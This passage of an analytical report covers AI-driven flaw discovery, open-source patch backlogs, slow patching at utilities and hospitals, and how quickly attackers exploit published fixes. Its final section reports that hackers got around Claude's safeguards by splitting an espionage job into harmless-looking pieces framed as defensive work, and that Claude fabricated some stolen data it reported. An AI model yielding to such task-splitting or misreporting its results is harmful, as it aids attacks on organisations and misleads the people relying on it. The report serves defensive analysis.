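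In a separate count with similar results, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers have exploited. VulnCheck, a security company, takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic claimed. But they may also have been dangerous flaws that defenders fixed in time. Mosk's data don't settle which explanation is right, though the extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scale that predicts exploitation.

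### Where the outside researchers went

Many large software makers pay outsiders who report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom companies had credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, based on researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had switched to other companies' code rather than quit.

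If this is right, some of the benefit reached companies that never had the model, because skilled people began searching their software instead. The researchers also reported more flaws in Chinese products, although that result is based on few people. The changes per person are also small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each found about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Their finds there had already begun to drift down in 2025, which may explain part of the drop.

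### The queue in open-source software

A company can order its staff to fix its own code, but open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, even though many commercial products use their code. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

The model first finds a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who write the patch. Some maintainers ask for reports without this review, and Anthropic sends those directly.

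Anthropic replaces the dashboard's figures with each update, but others recorded the earlier ones. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) give the August figures.

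| Date | Candidates | Confirmed as real | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587 (counting only those the model rated high or critical) | 97 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 4,576 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by May and 5,087 by November. Two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidate flaws had led to a patch.

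The formula for the value of a lead used a fix rate of 70% for the flaws found. If only 12% are fixed, the first mover can neutralise at most about 7% of the flaws its rival finds, down from 42%. The 7% figure is too low for software as a whole, because companies such as Mozilla fix their own code much faster. It may be roughly right for open-source projects, at least for the lead that ended in November.

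Maintainers have also released patches at a fairly steady pace of about 100 a month since May, while the number of reports has more than tripled. At the pace since August, they would need about four years to patch the reports already waiting. Some of those reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without outside review. Others were recent, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. The real wait is probably shorter than four years, but it would have to be far shorter to fit within a seven-month lead.

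Much of the delay comes before maintainers receive a report. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates. They had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reviewed reports had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many others. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) calculated that sending out the whole backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace at that time. The backlog has since grown from about 21,400 unreported candidates to nearly 33,000.

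A comparison from May suggests that, for patching flaws, who is responsible for the code matters more than how strong the model is. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were mostly fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers to do it.

VulnCheck judges Glasswing much more harshly, counting only 217 fixes. That number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual finds that has never matched the dashboard. VulnCheck's Garrity noticed in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. He is right that such gaps make the programme hard to audit. But neither record includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*), so neither can show that the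 programme as a whole has failed.

### What maintainers made of the reports

Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Firefox is the best case because it has paid developers and updates itself on most computers.

Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. The kernel's maintainers have patched them. Some of the other finds matter for infrastructure too. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake banking website that looked genuine. Anthropic's list also includes open62541, which lets industrial equipment exchange data, and DHIS2, which many countries' health ministries use to manage records and statistics.

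Maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now get high-quality reports, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list. Better reports do not necessarily mean less work, because maintainers have to fix the flaws in good reports but can throw away bad ones. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The serious flaws that were patched took an average of two weeks to fix.

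Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's count. Maintainers therefore have to spend time working out for themselves which reports are urgent.

In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service that sends reports, without human review, straight to projects that sign up. Maintainers check the reports themselves, which avoids the queue at the outside firms. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with reports of serious flaws.

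The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have published 34 reports from the scanner. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine, according to VulnCheck. They therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports they had judged, whereas the outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the firms' figure includes real bugs that maintainers already know about or won't fix, and curl is an unusually hard program to find flaws in. But 94% is still a poor guide to how many unreviewed reports a maintainer will find useful.

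### Are the finds drying up?

Anthropic's models have found only a handful of minor flaws in curl, whose maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools.

Across all the projects, the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 between late August and early November. Anthropic was also using newer models and reporting flaws in more projects, so this growth doesn't show that the supply is endless. A better test would be to scan the same version of a program repeatedly and see how quickly new finds become rare.

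By November the ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of Anthropic's own. That definition doesn't support VulnCheck's view that the duplicates are a sign of other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. The duplicates might mean that the models are running out of new flaws to find in some programs, or just that one mistake causes several different crashes.

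There is some evidence that other searchers found the same flaws as Anthropic. According to Garrity, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The security company AISLE also found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that independent searchers sometimes find the same flaw within months of each other, but they don't show how often this happens.

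The argument for a lead depends on how much the flaws that defenders find overlap with those that China in particular finds, and none of the Glasswing figures measure that. But Z.ai's models and Anthropic's have both reportedly found flaws in the Linux kernel. Once both companies have published the details, researchers could count the flaws that both sets of models found.

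## How fast do fixes reach power, water and hospitals?

Mosk's repair times only cover the period until a software maker publishes its fix. How soon the fix is installed then depends on the people who run the machines, and part of the lead has passed before they can start. If finding a flaw and publishing a fix takes three months, a six-month lead leaves them about three months to install it.

### From a published patch to a running pump

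At the hypothetical water utility, the maker of the pump program publishes its patch on day 40, and the engineer installs it on day 200. She spends most of those 160 days waiting.

First she has to find out that the utility runs the program, and which version it uses. This takes her until day 60 because nobody has kept a list of the utility's software. Many industrial sites have similar gaps. SANS Institute (2025), a security training organisation, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals. According to a summary by Dragos (2025), 31% had no central inventory of remote access, and only 10% had a full view of the computers that supervise their equipment.

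One system missing from an inventory can be enough to let attackers in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that learned of a critical flaw in its web software in March 2017. Equifax patched its servers within days but overlooked one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million people.

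Next, the engineer asks the manufacturer of the 1990s controller whether the new version will work with it, and gets an answer on day 120. Many manufacturers require control systems to stay at particular patch levels, according to Claroty's *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security*, so an operator can't simply install a fix the day it appears. Sometimes the fix also has to pass through several companies. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in 2014, owners of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but users of industrial control systems containing OpenSSL had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. That took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

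By day 130 the engineer has tested the new version on a spare machine. She then waits until day 200, when demand for water has fallen enough for her to run the pumps by hand. She installs the new version in one day, checks that the pumps start, stop and raise alarms as they should, and keeps a copy of the old version in case they don't.

### Why control systems take longer than office computers

A town may lose its water if an update breaks a pump controller, whereas a broken office laptop disrupts one person's morning. The operator of a plant that has run for ten years without trouble has to weigh the familiar danger of an outage caused by the update against an attack that may never come. Skipping the update can be reasonable as long as few attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

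Plants and hospitals rarely schedule shutdowns for security updates, and they keep equipment for decades. Controllers and imaging machines often outlast their manufacturer's support, and then nobody writes patches for them. Safety rules may also require an operator to repeat certification tests after changing a system that prevents explosions. Hospitals can't write their own patches for medical devices such as scanners, so they mostly wait for the manufacturer, which does not normally need US Food and Drug Administration review for an update that only improves security.

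Some weaknesses will never get a patch. Many industrial devices obey any command that reaches them, because their designers expected only trusted machines on the network. Such a weakness comes from the design rather than a programming mistake, so it may never receive a CVE number. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which summarises the company's annual review, 25% of the industrial advisories published in 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other remedy. In several cases, Dragos told manufacturers about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for them to warn the public.

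### Measured repair times

The best data concern CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracks how quickly organisations fix them. CyberScoop reports that its patching sample covers more than 13,000 organisations. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes the records that the security company Qualys contributed. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance and measures time from when CISA adds the flaw to the list.

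| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a listed flaw completely (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open after 28 days (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Instances that organisations fixed before CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 16.6% | 12.1% |

Qualys's figures look much better than Verizon's, probably because they count repairs differently. If a company patches 990 of its 1,000 machines, Qualys counts 99% of the instances as closed, but Verizon does not count the flaw as completely fixed. Verizon's measure is more relevant to an attack, because an attacker can still use the other ten machines. On Qualys's measure, organisations closed 65% of instances within four weeks, slightly better than the fast case in the earlier formula for the value of a lead. But about 9% of instances, some 47 million,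 had no prospect of being repaired soon.

In 2025, organisations closed more instances of software flaws than in any earlier year, and their median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. But the total number of instances grew faster, from 296 million to 527 million. Early access to Mythos Preview could make this worse, because the companies that received it now disclose about twice as many flaws, and the same staff have to install the fixes. However, one update can contain hundreds of fixes, as Firefox 150 did, and users install them all at once.

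These figures are probably too optimistic for flaws that a first mover finds. Every flaw on CISA's list comes with a public warning that attackers are using it, but a flaw that Mythos Preview finds and the software's maker quietly repairs does not. The closest comparison is the last row of the table, which shows that organisations had fixed only about one in eight instances before CISA listed the flaw. That figure is too low for this purpose, though, because CISA lists some flaws within days of the patch, or before there is one.

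Tenable (2025) studied 17 flaws in internet-facing devices, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways staff use to log in from outside, and found that repairs often lagged by months. Yet these devices should be among the easiest to repair, since an organisation has few of them and their makers usually publish patches. In Verizon's previous report, they accounted for 22% of the breaches that exploited a software flaw, up from 3% a year earlier.

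There is much less public data on patch times for control systems. In the SANS survey, almost one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate, but that measures recovery from an attack rather than patch times. TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), based on a survey of 200 executives, describes a wide gap between how often companies patch and how much of their equipment the patches cover. TXOne sells protection for equipment that can't be patched, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

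### Do deadlines help?

On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total control of the machine. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

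At one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, as CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies had until 7 December to fully implement the directive, including for their operational technology, according to Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* (2026).

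The directive does not bind private utilities or hospitals. Large American power companies have their own rule, CIP-007, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. At least every 35 days, they must check which new security patches apply to their more important grid systems. They then have another 35 days to install each patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. A company that follows the rule therefore does one or the other within about 70 days, which would fit into the three months that a six-month lead leaves. But a company that writes a plan can still leave the flaw open. The rule does not cover most local distribution networks.

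Some evidence suggests that regulation helps. In the SANS survey, regulated sites that had incidents reported about half as many financial losses, injuries and other safety effects as unregulated ones. The rules may not be the cause, because regulated sites may also be larger and better staffed.

### The organisations that gain least

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that the usual debate about whether AI favours attack or defence doesn't apply to most organisations, because it assumes that defenders spend more when the threat grows. Google does, but what the paper calls "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

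Such organisations have often escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection. If software can run most of an attack, even a small organisation is worth attacking. AI can also work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs, so each day of delay in installing the patch becomes more dangerous.

They go through what AI offers defenders and find that little of it reaches these organisations soon:

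- **Writing fixes faster** helps software makers, but slow writing isn't what leaves most systems open. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, reports that makers fixed 96.9% of its finds within its deadline.
- **Checking code before release** prevents new flaws, but most of the code now in use is already written.
- **Keeping an inventory** might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. Each organisation has to fit such a tool to its own mixture of machines, however.
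- **Spotting intruders** may eventually favour defenders strongly, but somebody has to pay for the system and run it.

Organisations that wait for an attack before they invest may also be hiring at the same time as everyone else. Reform can be slow even when there is money for it. Equifax's audit found eight weaknesses in its patching about two years before the breach, and the company had not corrected several of them when the hackers arrived.

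Murphy and Stone's argument fits hospitals well. In Verizon's data, 99% of healthcare breaches had a financial motive, so cheaper attacks should make more hospitals worth attacking. The argument fits utilities less well, because 71% of their breaches involved espionage. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to make money from attacking a water utility, so small utilities may never have had much of the protection that Murphy and Stone expect them to lose. However, Verizon's utilities category includes large power companies, and Verizon warns that differences between industries partly reflect who reports breaches.

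The part of the argument about money and staff does apply to small water utilities. CSIS wants them to get public funding and technical expertise from private companies. It also says that AI tools for monitoring and repair have so far worked best in pilots and controlled settings.

The argument is weakest where a supplier does the patching. A small hospital that rents its records system as an online service gets each fix when the supplier installs it, and may be safer than a large hospital that runs its own servers. Murphy and Stone accept this and recommend choosing suppliers partly on their security record. But nobody can remotely patch a controller that has no internet connection or whose manufacturer closed years ago.

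### Attackers usually start in the office

Attackers rarely begin with the controller. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* reports that they typically enter through office systems, remote-access equipment and internet-facing devices, then move inward. In 2025, 73% of industrial advisories concerned equipment deep inside a plant, and 22% concerned systems at the boundary with the office network. A utility with little time could therefore patch the boundary first and leave most of its controllers until the next shutdown.

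Dragos recommends much the same. It judged that 3% of industrial flaws needed immediate action in 2025, 71% could wait for maintenance or some other protection, and 27% were not worth fixing. Attackers were using only about 4%. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that researchers had confirmed real-world use of 29 of the 2,203 industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025 with high or critical ratings, or 1.3%.

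If these shares hold, protecting a power station during a six-month lead is much easier than you would expect from the number of unpatched controllers. But the shares come from a time when writing an industrial exploit took rare skill, so attackers reused the few exploits they had. A rival with a model as good as Mythos Preview might use many more, and the ranking would then go out of date just as the lead ended.

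Starting at the boundary still makes sense, because even an attacker with a hundred exploits for a controller has to reach it before using them. But defenders have to be quick, because Dragos says a group it calls SYLVANITE exploits new flaws in internet-facing devices before most owners have patched them, then hands its access to other hackers who specialise in industrial targets. Some plants also have no real boundary. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, counted nearly 20 million industrial devices and services visible on the public internet.

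### Stolen passwords and weak settings

A patch doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with an employee's password. Of the industrial incidents that Dragos has been called in to investigate, 73% involved stolen credentials for a VPN or a jump host, a computer that staff use to reach the control network.

By contrast, Verizon found that across all industries, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%. In healthcare the figures were 20% and 11%, and phishing, which tricks staff into letting the attacker in, accounted for another 14%. Dragos reports a higher share for stolen credentials partly because it counts cases over many years in which they played any role, while Verizon counts only the first step of recent breaches. On Verizon's figures, patching every flaw in time would have closed the entry route in about a fifth of hospital breaches,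 though some of those attackers would have found another way in.

Weak settings can take longer to correct than software flaws. Verizon found that companies that supply other organisations took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. They took less than a month to correct half of the cases where multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, was missing or badly secured. But only 23% of the companies corrected all of those cases.

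A utility can require a second proof of identity for remote access without stopping its pumps. For the many plants that let engineers and suppliers log in from outside, this may be more useful during a lead than another month of finding flaws.

### Protecting a system without a patch

Operators can also make a flaw harder to reach by segmenting their networks, so that someone who breaks into the billing office's computers can't get from there to the pumps. Dragos found poor separation between office and control networks in 81% of its assessments, so most of the sites it assesses would benefit a lot from segmentation. However, its customers may not be typical, and it has a financial interest in the finding because it sells security services.

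Operators can go further by cutting vital control systems off from other networks during a crisis. In July, CISA (2026), the FBI, Australia's cyber agency and other partners published CI Fortify guidance on how to do this. Operators first map the connections, then build points where they can physically separate them and rehearse disconnecting in stages. The agencies call physical isolation the "most risk-effective solution" and suggest temporary measures for operators who can't manage it.

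Like other layers of defence, isolation works even against flaws that no one has found. But while the equipment is disconnected, suppliers can't repair it remotely, the office loses its live readings, and the utility may need extra staff on site. Most operators could accept that for a week during a crisis but not for years. An attacker who is already inside may also have done the damage before anyone disconnects the equipment.

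Even the federal directive takes measures other than patching into account. If an agency takes a vulnerable machine off the internet, the machine may qualify for a later deadline. Replacing old equipment solves the problem more thoroughly, since the new controller can come with support and proper authentication. But a utility has to budget for the controller, order it and wait for a shutdown to install it.

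AI may shorten some of the steps by building an inventory from network traffic, working out which flaws don't matter on a particular machine and helping with tests. Abbasi argues that adding staff will never close the gap, and that organisations need systems that install fixes automatically. Qualys sells such systems, but they suit laptops better than turbines. If an AI tool did the inventory and testing at the invented utility in an afternoon, the engineer would be ready on day 100, a month earlier. She would still wait until day 200 to install the patch, because the town uses less water then.

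### What could be finished within six months?

The table below is a judgement based on this evidence. It assumes that a fix appears three months into a six-month lead.

| Sector | Largely repairable in the remaining three months | Mostly not repairable by then |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Office computers, websites, services that suppliers run for them | Old in-house software |
| Large power companies | Office systems, remote access, many supervisory computers | Controllers that must wait for a planned shutdown |
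| Hospitals | Office computers, records systems that suppliers host | Scanners and other medical devices, unsupported machines |
| Small water and power utilities | Remote access and hosted services, if they get help | Most control equipment |

Banks are best placed to apply fixes because most of their work runs on ordinary computers, which they can update without stopping a physical process. But money and staff don't guarantee a complete repair. Equifax was a large financial company with a security department, and it still failed to patch all its systems. Large power companies already check for patches every 35 days and could probably secure the routes into their plants, but few could update every controller.

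A hospital could patch much of its office network in three months and still have a scanner connected to it that no longer gets security updates. Its best option is to move the scanner to a separate part of the network. Small water utilities would gain least from patches, but with outside help many could, in well under six months, take exposed equipment off the internet and require a second proof of identity for remote logins.

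## What can attackers do before the fixes are installed?

At the hypothetical water utility, the pumps stay open to attack for 160 days after the software company publishes its fix. During that time, an attacker no longer has to discover the flaw to use it.

### A fix is also a clue

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find the mistake that was fixed. If the source code is secret, this used to take an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do it. If the software is open source, anyone can read the change as soon as a programmer proposes it.

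Exploiting a flaw that someone else has found takes less skill than finding one. A rival whose models are too weak to find a flaw may therefore still be able to exploit it once the fix is published. The rival finds flaws later than the first mover does, but each published fix reveals one that the first mover has already found.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had AI agents try to exploit 152 publicly fixed flaws in the Linux kernel on Android, which uses that kernel. Using only publicly available models, the agents produced 17 working exploits. A working exploit took a median of 14.3 hours and cost a median of $321, while the fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, so anyone who relied on the bulletins would have missed most of them.

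The $321 figure excludes the cost of failures, and the 181-day figure is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. The exploits start from an app on the phone, so an attacker would first have to get the victim to install it.

Criminals already attack this way without such a head start. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim within four hours. They eventually got into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

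### When a rumour is enough

On 11 August, somebody reported a flaw in cohttp, a library for building websites in the programming language OCaml. Programmers published a proposed fix on 14 August and released it on 20 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, noticed someone trying to exploit this kind of flaw on his website about ten minutes after the proposed fix appeared, according to his account quoted in Willison's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026).

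Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description of the flaw (tl;dr sec, *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*). He concluded that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the patch came out (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

The ten-minute timing may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners try common attacks on websites all day. Madhavapeddy's own test is stronger evidence, but it covers only one flaw in one library, and he knew that the flaw was there. An agent that also had to investigate false rumours would waste much of its time.

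Still, the observation undermines the embargo, the usual practice in which maintainers keep a serious flaw secret for days or weeks while they prepare the fix. An embargo works if outsiders who hear that a flaw exists can't figure out what it is. In October, two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, leaked before their fix was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

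Madhavapeddy considered three remedies and found a problem with each:

- Maintainers can prepare the fix in a private copy of the project, but on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, they then lose their automatic tests.
- They can release fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome. But Chrome is a single program, while a library sits inside many products that its maintainers don't control.
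- Cloud companies can block an attack before it reaches their customers' servers, but open-source projects have no such company to protect all their users.

The earlier formula for the value of a lead assumed that nobody else would learn of a flaw before its fix came out. A first mover that has found thousands of unfixed flaws can't count on this, because it has to tell many maintainers about them. A rival's AI agent may be able to find a flaw from just the name of the program and a rough idea of the fault.

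### How soon do attackers use a new flaw?

Published measurements disagree, partly because each starts and stops the clock at a different point.

| Source of the data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and its security firm Mandiant (mean) | Patch comes out | First exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck (median) | CVE entry appears | First evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
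| Rapid7 (median) | Flaw becomes public | CISA adds it to its list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |

The Google figures appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the Rapid7 figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). All three count only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws.

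A negative time means that attackers started exploiting a flaw before a patch existed. An average of −7 days does not mean that most exploited flaws were zero-days, because a few attacks that began months early can pull the mean below zero. AI agents aren't the main cause of the negative average. Ezra and Zhang point out that it went negative before such agents existed, because spies and ransomware gangs were already using zero-days against internet-facing devices. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review, Kutscher (2026) also declines to call 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

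The best figures for 2026 come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which covers 495 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck learned of in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them by the day the CVE entry appeared. That share was down from 28.9% in 2025, but close to the 23.6% recorded in 2024 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). Attackers therefore relied slightly less on flaws that weren't yet public than they had in 2025, but they exploited public ones faster, with the median time to exploitation falling by a third.

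Attackers may be slower than these figures suggest. VulnCheck treats the date of the CVE entry as the day defenders learn of a flaw. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in August that a CVE number now takes three to four weeks to arrive instead of two or three days, so his fixes come out first. If other projects have the same problem, VulnCheck starts counting too late and the interval looks shorter than it is. The delay also hurts defenders directly, because an attacker watching the code sees the fix before a utility that waits for the CVE notice learns of it.

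Attackers also use old flaws. About 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). An operator can't assume a flaw is harmless just because nobody has used it yet.

### When a burst of fixes helps and when it hurts

Releasing many fixes at once makes the owners who install them safer, but it leaves the others with more publicly known weaknesses. Organisations take a median of 87 days to install fixes even for flaws that are under attack, according to Moody's figures reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

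Suppose a first mover finds 100 flaws in a program, and its rival already knows ten of them. If nobody publishes a fix, the rival can use those ten flaws against every machine for the next two years, which makes 240 "flaw-months" per machine (ten flaws × 24 months). If the first mover publishes all 100 fixes, the rival learns of the other 90 flaws, but each flaw stays open on a machine only until its owner installs the fix. The table gives the average exposure per machine over the two years.

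| Half of machines install a fix within | No fixes published | Published, and the rival exploits all 100 | Published, and the rival exploits 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 240 | 144 | 29 |
| 24 months | 240 | 1,731 | 346 |

In the last column, the rival exploits its own ten flaws and one in nine of the others, which is about the success rate of Shehada and Qian's agents. In both cases, publication makes the fast machines safer and the slow ones less safe.

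The example assumes that the rival finds nothing more in those two years. If it is about to build an equally good model and find most of the 100 flaws anyway, publication does little harm. For the slow machines, publication breaks even if the rival would find about 72 of the 100 flaws by itself. So the overlap between the two models matters here too, because the less they overlap, the more flaws a burst of fixes reveals that the rival would not have found itself.

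The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage attackers can do when organizations install fixes slowly. Ezra and Zhang recall that it struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The attackers didn't have to write the main exploit, because someone had leaked one that the US National Security Agency had built.

### Have attacks risen with disclosures?

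So far, the number of exploited flaws has risen more slowly than the number of published ones, if at all. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of CVEs had grown by 45% in six months. Mosk found no clear change in the number of exploited flaws at the companies with early access. Of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

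Google's figures are less reassuring. It counted 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed, rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited known flaws nearly tripled, from 2.5 a month to seven. That fits the idea that fixes give attackers more known flaws to exploit, although zero-days haven't become rarer. But the monthly numbers are small, and VulnCheck, which counts several times as many exploited flaws, found a rise of only 10% over the previous half-year.

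Growth may have been slow partly because attackers already had more known flaws than they could use. A plant with 60 open flaws isn't much easier to enter than one with 50. Extra flaws also didn't ease the shortage of skilled attackers. The print-server campaign, which started two months after Garrity's figures end, suggests that AI agents have begun to ease that shortage.

In March Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, forecast "a perfect storm for offense" over the next year or two. Alex Stamos expected two to three years of upheaval and thought that AI might write sophisticated exploits on demand within six months to a year, according to Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Shehada and Qian's exploits, eight months later, suggest that Stamos was about right on the technology. There is less evidence in the data that attackers have gained the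 advantage Mandia forecast. PentesterLab (2026) argued in July that defenders who change their code every week still have the advantage, because attackers have to keep rebuilding their exploits. That may well be true of websites, but it doesn't apply to pump controllers, whose code isn't changed every week.

### Two espionage campaigns run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's report, as summarised in Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including scouting the targets, breaking in, removing data and judging its value. The hackers built and supervised the framework, and got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking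 pieces and pretending the work was defensive.

Only "a handful" of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up the data and passwords it reported stealing. The hackers used ordinary open-source tools, but their speed was new, reaching several operations per second. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could watch the accounts, so it had better evidence than most outsiders, but some experts complained that it had shared too little for others to check its findings.

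The Israeli security company Dream described the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government on 12 August, after finding the hackers' working files in an online archive. Over about four days, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked the passwords of 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The agents also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Between waves of the attack, they searched for new techniques and corrected their own mistakes.

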